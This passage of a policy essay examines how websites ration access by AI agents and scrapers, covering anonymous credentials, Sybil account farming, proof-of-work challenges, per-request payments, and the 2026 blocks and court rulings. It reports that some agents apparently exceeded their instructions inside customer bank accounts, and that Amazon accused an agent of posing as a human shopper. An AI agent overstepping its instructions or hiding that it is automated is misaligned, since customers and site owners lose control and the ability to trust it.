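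A bot that visits a million sites can't ask its Anchor for a million Endorsements. Rescorla and Barnes therefore let it use the same Endorsement at every site, but only once per site in each time window. The bot proves to each new site, in zero knowledge, that it holds a valid Endorsement. This proof takes a lot of computation, so the bot makes it once and then uses a Credential, which takes less computation, for its ordinary requests.

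They are candid about what sites would lose:

| A site could still | A site could no longer |
|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | Admit or block a particular bot by name |
| Require bots to meet an Anchor's conditions | Audit what a particular bot has done |
| Treat bots differently from people | Build up a record for each bot |

The loss is deliberate because Rescorla and Barnes want to keep sites from discriminating against individual bots. Under their scheme, a shop could limit the Consumer Reports price checker but couldn't single it out and show it better prices. The shop also couldn't tell which bot had broken a promise to obey robots.txt. Narrower Anchors would restore some control, but an Anchor that vouches for only one bot would identify it as clearly as a signature.

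Anonymity seems to suit agents that read a few pages better than crawlers that copy whole sites. A rate limit is enough for a hotel whose main concern is server load, but a newspaper that objects to the use of its articles needs to know who took them.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on a different scarce resource, people. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it to show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are, and to vouch for an AI agent acting on their behalf.

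Each site would see its own lasting pseudonym for the holder, and neither the issuer nor other sites could trace it. This falls between the operator's pseudonyms in the previous section and the unlinkable visits of ARC. The hotel could ban an abuser permanently, since the issuer wouldn't provide a second credential, but it could also link all of a guest's visits. The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so someone who qualifies with five issuers could hold five.

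### A thousand farmed accounts

Even if ARC perfectly enforces a limit of 100 requests a day per credential, one party with 1,000 farmed accounts that each qualify for a credential can make 100,000. If the accounts cost 10 cents each and last 30 days, the farmer can make 3 million requests to the hotel for $100, or about 0.003 cents each. A farmer who uses the same accounts at 50 sites that accept them pays a fiftieth as much per request.

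This is the Sybil problem again, and Schlesinger and colleagues state it as a product. If an abuser holds *E* Endorsements and can make *X* requests with each before losing access, the total is

*X* × *E*

A Moderator can reduce *X* by starting everyone with a small allowance. With 10 requests each, the 1,000 accounts can make only 10,000 requests in total before they have to earn more. But an honest agent that needs 40 pages for a hotel search would also run out, and a patient account farmer can have every account behave well until its allowance grows.

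Reducing *E* is mainly up to the Anchors, which must ration Endorsements and make accounts hard to farm. At the $100 registration fee that Rescorla and Barnes mention, 1,000 credentials would cost $100,000. That would deter most scrapers, but the fee would also deter many hobbyists. Account farmers might also bypass registration by paying ordinary people for their unused allowances, much as residential proxy services rent people's home connections.

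Accepting more Anchors makes the problem worse. If the hotel accepts 20, someone with an account at each can get 20 Credentials and make 2,000 requests a day without farming anything. Anyone who steals one Anchor's key can create as many Endorsements as they like, and the hotel can't tell which Anchor those Endorsements came from.

Mozilla proposes measuring how much abuse comes through each Anchor without revealing which Anchor any individual uses. A browser would report its Anchor in encrypted pieces to separate organisations, none of which could read the report alone. Together they could add up thousands of reports and tell the hotel that, say, 40 percent of its abusive requests came through one email service. Mozilla already has experience with a similar system, Prio. However, the section on this feedback in the MoLE draft was only a placeholder, so the main defence against bad Anchors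 has no specification yet.

### Who would get to issue?

A site worried about token farming has good reason to trust only a few large companies as issuers. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that this would harm legitimate visitors who have no relationship with an issuer, including Tor users, security researchers, web archives and people with unusual browsers. It also predicts that token farming will push issuers towards hardware attestation, in which a chip in the device certifies the software running on it.

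That would bring back the main objection to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal Google abandoned in 2023. The proposal would have had a third party certify a visitor's browser, operating system and device to websites. Mozilla argues that building a new browser would have become virtually impossible if sites had admitted only approved ones. Mozilla has a similar complaint about Apple's Private Access Tokens, which use Privacy Pass but depend on Apple's control of the device.

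PACT's designers reply that an Endorsement needn't depend on approved hardware, because it can rest on a subscription, a phone number or an old account. Any site can become an Anchor, and each Moderator chooses which Anchors to accept. Cloudflare, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, also tests its approach by asking whether anyone in the world could build their own device and browser and still get access to the web. It adds, "If that property cannot hold, we should stop."

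The reply does distinguish PACT from Google's proposal, since a homemade browser could carry an Endorsement from a VPN company. But it doesn't rule out hardware attestation, because Anchors set their own criteria and could endorse only approved devices.

The reply is also less convincing about concentration, because parts of the design favour large issuers. A Moderator that adds a small, weak Anchor may have to lower the starting allowance for everyone while gaining few visitors. To protect privacy, Schlesinger and colleagues would also let browser makers disable Anchors with too few users, because visitors are easier to identify in a small group. A new Anchor might therefore need many users before its Endorsements worked at all, and browser makers would gain some control over who can issue them. Large Moderators benefit too, because they see more behaviour and can enforce a ban on more sites.

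Mozilla promises that visitors with no Endorsement will face the same CAPTCHAs and logins as today. Sites could make that experience worse once most people carry Credentials. To discourage this, the MoLE drafts call for browsers to randomly ignore some requests for a Credential when the site doesn't require one. A site that treated every visitor without a Credential as a bot would then turn away some of its ordinary customers. But a site can still require Credentials, and neither the random refusals nor the choice of Anchors would help a web archive that no accepted Anchor will endorse.

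## Would charging for each request ration access better?

Charging for each request has one clear advantage over a rate limit, which is that a client can't escape the charge by splitting into many identities. But the charge is hard to collect. Requiring computation instead of money burdens scrapers too little and people too much, and most of the measured payments in money seem to come from parties paying themselves.

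The argument for charging is that operators bear little of the cost of their agents' requests. When an agent searches for a hotel room, for example, the hotel pays for the server time and the operator pays next to nothing. So the operator has reason to send any request that might be slightly useful, including many worth less than they cost the hotel. If the hotel charged what each search costs it, the operator would drop those requests, and the hotel wouldn't need to judge who was asking.

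Suppose the hotel charges 0.2 cents a page. An agent that opens 40 pages before booking a room pays 8 cents, which its user would hardly notice. A collector who wants a million pages pays $2,000, so they have a reason to skip pages that haven't changed. At a price of *p* per request, *R* requests cost *pR* whether they come from one address or a thousand farmed accounts.

### Payment in computation

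In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that email senders spend processing time on each message instead of paying money. This idea is called proof of work, and its best-known version is Adam Back's Hashcash. The sender looks for a number that, combined with the recipient's address and the time, produces a hash beginning with a set number of zeros. Finding one takes trial and error, but the recipient can check it with a single calculation. Because the hash covers the address and the time, a spammer can't reuse one solution for many recipients.

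Anubis applies the same idea to websites. Xe Iaso released it in January 2025, after AI scrapers had overwhelmed Iaso's own code server. By later that year people had downloaded it nearly 200,000 times, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, and its users included UNESCO and the video software project FFmpeg. Iaso, in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, describes how it works:

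1. A browser requests a page. Anubis, which sits in front of the site, answers with a script and a challenge.
2. The script tries one number after another until the hash of the challenge and the number begins with enough zeros.
3. The browser returns the number. Anubis checks it and stores a signed cookie in the browser.
4. The cookie admits the browser for a week, after which it must solve a new challenge.

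Each extra zero multiplies the average work by 16. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, measured about 2 million hashes a second on a small cloud machine that Google provides free, which implies these times:

| Leading zeros | Average number of hashes | Time on that machine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the default in August 2025) | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.5 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 8 seconds |

At the default setting, Ormandy estimated, that one machine could earn a week's access to 11,508 sites in about six minutes.

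A site could require far more work, but human visitors' devices would have to do it too. Suppose every page required one second of work from a processor core, and a core costs 5 cents an hour to rent. Scraping a million pages would take 278 core-hours and cost about $14. If 10,000 people a day each opened 8 pages on the hotel's site, they would wait a combined 22 hours a day. To match a price of 0.2 cents a page, the hotel would have to require 144 core-seconds per page, which might take an old phone several times as long.

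Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), found the same problem with email. They estimated that an average computer sent 60 legitimate messages a day, leaving out mailing lists, and calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be in two cases:

- If spammers bought their own computers and could charge advertisers 0.1 cents a message, the puzzle had to hold each machine to 2,000 messages a day, or 43 seconds of work per message.
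- If spammers hijacked a million computers, cutting spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail meant a limit of 250 messages a day, or 346 seconds each.

Both limits are well above the average of 60, but many people send mail in bursts. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Converted to hourly rates, the limits would have obstructed between 5 and 13 percent of legitimate senders.

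Hijacked computers are the harder objection to answer, since spammers pay nothing for the work those machines do. According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that these computers made proof of work unusable for email. Adam Back used Hashcash more modestly, to keep legitimate mail out of spam filters without requiring it from everyone. A site could likewise let a suspicious-looking visitor do some computational work instead of refusing the visit.

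### What Anubis did for the sites that installed it

Several sites report large initial gains. In a forum thread, *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a staff member at the Finnish publishing services Journal.fi and Edition.fi wrote that traffic had fallen by 60 to 70 percent within a few months, with no reports of real visitors being blocked. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because a reader who can't open a site may leave without reporting it. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, also reported good results before it replaced Anubis with Fastly's bot filtering in 2026.

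The computation Anubis requires probably explains little of this. Iaso writes that most AI scrapers couldn't run the script or lacked the modern browser features it needs. Anubis therefore mainly tests for an up-to-date browser, and a scraper can pass by running one. According to Fayolle and colleagues, Anubis's own documentation states that proof of work should complement stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

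In the Fedora Project's *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, an administrator for the Linux distribution reported in December 2025 that Anubis had largely stopped scrapers on known cloud services, but not another group that arrived from hundreds of thousands of addresses. The administrator suspected that these scrapers ran inside home users' browsers, through free plugins whose terms permit it. If so, the plugins' users supply the computation, as with the hijacked computers of 2004.

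Kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux, has published the most detailed figures. Borisov, in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, reports that the site receives about 6 million requests a day for pages showing individual code changes, and that Anubis blocks about two-thirds of them. The rest keep 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores busy, more than all legitimate use combined. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site and posts as Ryabitsev-Prime, said in August 2026 that Anubis and some extra checks removed about 45 percent of all requests. This figure may be lower because it covers a different set of requests.

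By then the bots were solving challenges with five zeros. Six zeros made the site usable "only to extremely patient people", according to another post in the monsieuricon account's thread.

By Borisov's numbers, the server uses roughly 0.65 core-seconds to produce each page that gets through. Solving a five-zero challenge takes about half a core-second on Ormandy's machine, and one solution can cover a week of pages. Scrapers therefore probably still use less computing time on the challenges than the site uses to serve them.

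Iaso acknowledges that Anubis also blocks visitors who use text-only browsers, turn off scripts or own machines too old to update, and that it can keep a site out of search engines. Ormandy, who couldn't read the Linux mailing list without a desktop browser, argues that proof of work is backwards, because AI companies have plenty of computing power and the people it blocks often don't.

A site could instead set puzzles that make a language model generate a lot of text, which costs the agent's operator money. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) presents word puzzles of this kind that cost up to 9.2 times as much to solve as to create. One browser agent got through all the puzzles on a test site in 2 to 5 minutes, while people took 11 minutes to solve only some of them. A site would therefore need a way to recognise people and exempt them.

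Whatever the puzzle, the site gains nothing from the work itself. Solving it wastes the scraper's electricity, and the site still has to pay for its servers. Charging the scraper money would help cover that bill.

### A payment with HTTP 402

The web's designers reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", in the 1990s, but never settled how a client should pay. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, supplies a method. It usually moves USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. If the hotel charged 0.2 cents for a room search, its first reply might look like this (simplified, with invented values):

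```
HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required

price:   0.002 USDC
network: Base
payTo:   0x7A3f...
```

The purchase then continues as follows:

1. The agent's software compares the price with the budget its user has set.
2. If the price is acceptable, the software signs an authorisation to move 0.002 USDC to the hotel's address, and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
3. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's transaction fee, known as gas.
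4. The hotel's server sends the search results.

The agent can pay the hotel without having an account or revealing who owns it. But the server still has to answer the first request for free, so a client that ignores the price can keep the server busy sending 402s, just as it could with 429s.

Fees are a serious obstacle at such small prices. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* notes that a fixed card fee would far exceed a payment of a fraction of a cent. Blockchain transaction fees, known as gas, are lower but still matter. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the gas for 136.7 million x402 payments at about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. That is more than the hotel's whole price, and the scheme works only because facilitators currently absorb the fee.

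A price that covered only server costs would be smaller still. At 5 cents per core-hour, the 0.65 core-seconds used for each kernel.org page cost about 0.0009 cents, so the gas fee would be nearly 300 times the price.

Selling requests in batches solves this. If the hotel sold 1,000 pages for $2 in one payment, gas fees would be about 0.13 percent of the price. Batches could also protect privacy. Anyone can read the blockchain, so an agent that pays for each page from the same wallet leaves a public record of where it spends. With anonymous credits like those in the previous section, the hotel could sell a balance once and deduct from it without linking the visits.

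### Products announced, payments measured

Cloudflare announced pay-per-crawl in July 2025 as a private test. A site sets a price per request and decides whether each crawler may enter free, must pay or is blocked. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives an HTTP 402 ("Payment Required") response with the price. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money on to the site, which avoids a separate transaction fee for every page.

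In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets for agents. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, explains that paid access now extends beyond crawlers to any caller and any resource. Galilee and colleagues describe an agent that carries a wallet with a budget its user sets once, and a Monetization Gateway that lets a site start charging in a few clicks. They suggest that a recipe site that never made a profit from advertising could make one by charging a fraction of a cent per fetch. That depends on volume, since at 0.2 cents per fetch a site that needs $3,000 a month must sell 1.5 million fetches.

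Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and web companies launched in September 2025, lets sites state terms but does not collect money. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a licence file. The licence can allow free use, or it can require credit to the source, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Compliance is voluntary, as with the rest of robots.txt.

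These are descriptions of products, and they don't show how much anyone pays. x402 is easier to measure because its payments are public. Ling and colleagues examined 280 days of payments on Base, the main blockchain for x402, up to June 23, 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, and sorted them by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets:

| Kind of payment | Share of payments (%) |
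|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed loop | 21.20 |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of wallets | 63.78 |
| Unattributed: the money left any group the researchers could identify | 15.02 |

The fictitious payments made up 54 percent of the value, leaving at most $20.3 million that might be genuine. Only $187,861 can be shown to have reached a service listed in the protocol's main catalogue. True demand lies between those figures. An internal payment isn't necessarily fake, since a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern, but it doesn't show that independent buyers have adopted the system.

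Most sellers earned almost nothing. The 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, and 624 of them had ever received a payment. Those 624 received a median total of $3.96. Inflating counts costs little while facilitators pay the gas fees, and Ling and colleagues think rewards linked to activity encourage it.

Other counts support this. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the analytics firm Artemis classed an average of 63.94 percent of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, although Artemis keeps its method secret. Visa's adjusted figures are $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions, which averages about 14 cents each, but Visa calls the average payment a fraction of a cent. crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reports that payments above $1 made up about 95 percent of the value by early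 2026, so very little of the money came from the tiny payments that a charge per page would produce.

Publishers' income from AI comes from licensing agreements rather than charges for each request. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most of them negotiated individually. They expect that licensing will not fully replace lost advertising and referral income. Their review, published a year after pay-per-crawl began, gives no figures for its volume or revenue.

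### Scrapers that won't pay, and copies that cost nothing

The economic argument assumed that every visitor pays. Few sites would charge people to open a page, so a site that charges agents must distinguish them from people, which brings back all the problems of detection. A scraper that already poses as a browser has no reason to stop posing and start paying.

Such a scraper will pay only if that is cheaper than evasion. If rented home IP addresses and a real browser let it fetch a page for 0.05 cents, it won't pay the hotel's price of 0.2 cents. The price of hired solvers similarly limits what a CAPTCHA can cost an attacker. Better detection makes evasion more expensive, which lets the hotel charge more. Charging for requests therefore depends on the other controls and can't replace them.

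A charge per request is also a better way to charge for server load than for content. An AI company could buy a newspaper article once, store it and answer a million questions from it. This would put little load on the newspaper's servers, but the newspaper would be paid only once. RSL's fee per answer is meant to deal with this, but the newspaper can't count the answers itself, so it has to trust the company's figures.

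The hotel has a different reason for caution, since it wants customers' agents to visit. A charge might send them to a rival that shows its rooms for free. The hotel could deduct the 8 cents from the bill of anyone who books, so that only searches that don't end in a booking would cost anything.

### Free allowances, and who collects the toll

Charging for each request favours those with the most money, and wealth is a poor measure of how useful a request is. At 0.2 cents a page, collecting 10 million pages would cost $20,000. A large AI company could easily pay that, but the cost might end a doctoral student's project or a small web archive.

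As a partial answer, Galilee and colleagues suggest that a non-profit that publishes data could block anyone who exceeds its rate limit, let them pay to continue, and use the money to cover the cost of the extra load. Ordinary users would pay nothing. This suits public information much better than charging for every page.

But the free allowance brings back the Sybil problem. If each identity gets *F* free pages a day and further pages cost *p* each, a collector will add identities instead of paying for pages whenever a new identity costs less than *pF* a day. With 60 free pages at 0.2 cents each, the allowance is worth 12 cents, so renting another address for one cent is much cheaper than paying for the pages. To remove that incentive, the hotel would have to limit each address to 5 free pages, far too few for a 40-page search. It could exempt known archives that sign their requests, but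 this would help an established archive more than an unknown student, and the site would have to judge who is asking after all.

If load is the only concern, a site could charge only when it is busy. An archive could then crawl for free at night, while an agent that needed an answer at a busy time would pay. x402 includes a scheme for variable prices, but Ling and colleagues found it almost unused. Of the 259 listings that offered it, 185 came from one address that had never settled a payment on Base.

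The companies that handle the payments may also gain a lot of power. Galilee and colleagues warn that a few companies could come to control discovery, identity and payments. They respond that x402 and the other specifications are open, and that site owners can choose their own payment processors. Open specifications make switching possible, but they haven't yet produced much competition. A single facilitator dominated on each of the two blockchains that Ling and colleagues studied.

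Cloudflare also blocks training crawlers by default on new sites and sells a way to charge them, so it stands to gain if more sites charge crawlers for access. Some of the most heavily loaded sites would rather not depend on such a company. Fedora's administrator expressed a "strong aversion" to non-free services like Cloudflare and Akamai, and had already added processors to one of the overloaded servers instead.

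## Who decides which agents get in, and what does the law add?

The site usually decides, often by accepting its CDN's default. American law adds little to the site's power to exclude an agent that runs in the user's own browser, though it may add more when the agent runs on its operator's machines. European law gives robots.txt some legal force, but mainly against copying for AI training.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

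Meta first released its Muse agent in the United States in early September 2026, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times within five days. On September 20, Amazon told customers that it had blocked Muse. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, reports two of Amazon's reasons. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in their requests, and Amazon says Muse doesn't when making purchases. Muse can also open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asks, which Amazon regards as letting an undisclosed third party into the account. Amazon had already asked Meta to remove Muse from the site, without success, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

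Banks object mainly to agents that log in with a customer's password. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13 that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank still lets customers share their account data through open-banking providers, which pass it to other companies with the customer's consent. The broker Charles Schwab also calls agent logins unsafe for clients and blocks them. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, says a particular agent might try to log in 30 to 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

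The banks' fears may have some basis. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customer accounts and seemed to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Other companies have different reasons. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets, according to a report by The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Users reported that their agents could no longer open the Cars.com and Amtrak websites. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) notes that some such failures may be accidental, since agents can trigger systems built to stop scrapers and fraud.

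By contrast, several large shops let agents in. Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of shops to agents. In finance, the broker Robinhood announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each trade or purchase. The German bank Scalable Capital admitted AI assistants in August, but its customers must approve every trade and the assistants can't make payments.

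None of the companies that refused agents gave server load as its reason. Schwab could serve 50 extra logins a week without noticing, so a rate limit or a small charge wouldn't change its decision. Delegation comes closer to what the banks want. Schwab lets AI models connect through a server it controls, where it decides how they log in and forbids them to move money. Clients already trade this way, and Wurster says the practice is growing.

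### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on whether the law supports such a block began before Muse existed. It concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, and its built-in agent, the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose, as Amazon's terms required, when Comet was shopping for somebody. Amazon also said that Perplexity had disguised automated activity as human browsing and put customers' data at risk. According to Reuters, Perplexity had already rejected Amazon's claims and accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

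The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization. The customers had agreed to this access, but the court treated Amazon's permission as decisive.

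The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on March 30 and threw it out on August 4. According to the summary printed with *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the CFAA required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorization or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information, and that the loss reached $5,000 within a year. Amazon failed to show that Perplexity had "accessed" such a computer.

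Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the technical facts behind that conclusion:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with the user's instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back directions, such as what to click.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out.

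Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges decided that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. They also decided that receiving screenshots and returning directions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

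Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit itself went back to the district court. (Deutscher writes that the appeals court dismissed the case, but it only lifted the temporary order.)

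The ruling is narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as interference with property. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, for example by closing a customer's account.

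### Permission, blocks and where the agent runs

The appeals court never decided whether Perplexity had authorization, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, so an older decision by the same court still matters. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected people's Facebook data using passwords they had willingly shared. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could still withdraw the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter broke the law.

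Facebook had also blocked the company's IP addresses, but the letter mattered more. The court wrote in a footnote that getting around an IP block would not by itself be unauthorized use, because a blocked visitor may never learn that the site has withdrawn permission. A block's main legal value may therefore be the notice it gives. A 403 response with the message "automated agents may not use customer accounts" gives much better notice than a page that fails to load without explanation. A site must be able to identify an operator to send it a letter, so signed requests are useful even when the site plans to refuse them.

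With a local agent like Comet, the customer is the one accessing the site, so the site would have to direct that notice at its own customer, and few shops want to sue their customers. Hosted agents could be different. 杨 (2026), writing in a Chinese science newspaper (*美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*), reads the ruling as depending on an agent's architecture. On this reading, if the AI company's servers never contact the other site, the company merely supplies a tool and the user is responsible.

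Muse is a hosted agent, so Meta's computers contact the shop. Amazon would have a better argument against Meta than it had against Perplexity, though Meta could reply that each customer directs the computers and is still the one accessing the site. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the Assistant's visits to Amazon, so whether Meta or the customer accesses the site is still an open question.

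If courts draw the line there, sites would have the least legal help against local agents, which are already the hardest to block. Operators would then have a legal reason to move their agents onto users' devices.

### What robots.txt is worth in court

Ignoring robots.txt is not in itself illegal in the United States, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* notes. Publishers have tried to enforce it under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued in a case against OpenAI that robots.txt is such a measure, but a federal judge in New York rejected the argument in December 2025. The judge compared robots.txt to a keep-off-the-grass sign, which doesn't control access to the lawn.

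That seems right about how robots.txt works, since the server delivers a disallowed page to anyone who requests it. By the same reasoning, a login or a paywall is a much better candidate for protection, because it withholds the page. A CAPTCHA or a CDN's filter falls in between, because it refuses some visitors but gives the page to any visitor it classifies as human. It's unclear whether courts will call that effective control. A robots.txt file could still help a site show that a crawler's operator knew the site's wishes.

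In the European Union, a robots.txt file can change what a crawler's operator may lawfully do. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

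Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and to not circumventing barriers such as paywalls. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, which leaves a notable gap because Meta accounts for much of the measured AI crawling. Meta is still subject to the AI Act, but would have to show by other means that it respects reservations.

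European law protects rights in works, so it does little for a site whose problem is server load. A crawler that collects hotel prices every minute may copy nothing that copyright covers. The rules also apply less clearly to an agent that opens one page to answer a user's question than to a crawler gathering training data. The directive gives research organisations a separate right to mine works for scientific research, which a rights holder cannot remove through robots.txt. A site's server can still refuse their crawlers, and the researchers would then have to ask for access.

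### The right to refuse and the right to choose

Amazon says agents that buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Perplexity defends users' right to choose any AI they like, and Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer who sent it.

Civil liberties groups support the users' side, at least on anti-hacking law. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of that law, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. EFF, a digital-rights group that also filed a brief, defends automated access more generally because journalists, researchers, archives and comparison-shopping tools depend on it.

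Users have the better claim when an agent does only what they could do themselves and burdens the site no more than they would. A customer who may read their own order history can reasonably ask to let software read it for them. The claim is weaker for a bank transfer, where a mistake could empty an account and the bank may have to refund the money. Even then, the bank could give safe access to any agent that meets published conditions.

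Amazon's refusal of Meta's agent is harder to accept as a matter of principle because Amazon runs a rival agent, Buy for Me, which completes purchases on other companies' sites. Amazon wants Meta to respect a shop's decision about agents, but Gehan and McLaughlin of The Information report that some small retailers found their products listed through Buy for Me and complained that Amazon had never asked them. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* adds that outside agents threaten Amazon's advertising business and its control of data on shoppers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

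Banks also have money at stake. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could keep moving people's savings to whichever account pays most. According to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), American current accounts pay about 0.1 percent a year, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3 to 5 percent. A customer who moved $10,000 would gain $320 to $490 a year, largely at the old bank's expense. Wells Fargo's chief executive called the worry completely exaggerated, since customers can already switch online. Security concerns and commercial interests both give banks a reason to refuse agents, so an outsider can't tell the motive from the refusal alone.

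A CDN has wider reach than a dominant platform such as Amazon, because its defaults apply to many sites at once. But a site owner can change the CDN's setting or move to another company, while a shopper cannot make Amazon admit Muse. A dominant platform that runs its own agent therefore has the worse conflict of interest. Cloudflare also has a conflict, since it sells a way to charge the crawlers it blocks.

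Large operators can negotiate with the gatekeepers, as Meta did with Walmart, but small operators and non-profits have much less to offer. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only crawlers they have approved. News outlets have also blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive instead. Reddit did the same in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, says it has controls against bulk extraction and is reportedly negotiating to regain access.

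Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) observes that people who spent decades defending an open internet now cheer as sites close it off. Newspapers' fear that AI developers will train on archived copies of their articles is not unreasonable, since many developers already train on Common Crawl's archive. But when newspapers block archives, readers also lose an independent record of what the newspapers published and later changed.

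Private agreements can also tie users to one agent. Komaitis and Chowdhury want agents and sites to remain interoperable, so that nobody is stuck with an agent because it has become their gateway to the internet. If Muse works at Walmart and a newcomer's agent doesn't, people will choose Muse because of its contracts, however good the newcomer's software is. Open technical standards would help only if sites admitted any agent that complied. Meta and the company Sierra are developing one, the Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy"), which covers how an agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission.

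杨 notes that no country has specific rules on when a platform may block an agent, what objective reasons it needs or who should supervise it. A modest rule would require large platforms and CDNs to publish their conditions for admission, give reasons when they refuse an operator, and apply the same conditions to their own agents. Under such a rule, Schwab could still forbid all agents from moving money, and Amazon could still require agents to identify themselves, provided that its own Buy for Me did so on other shops' sites.

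### When an agent works around a refusal

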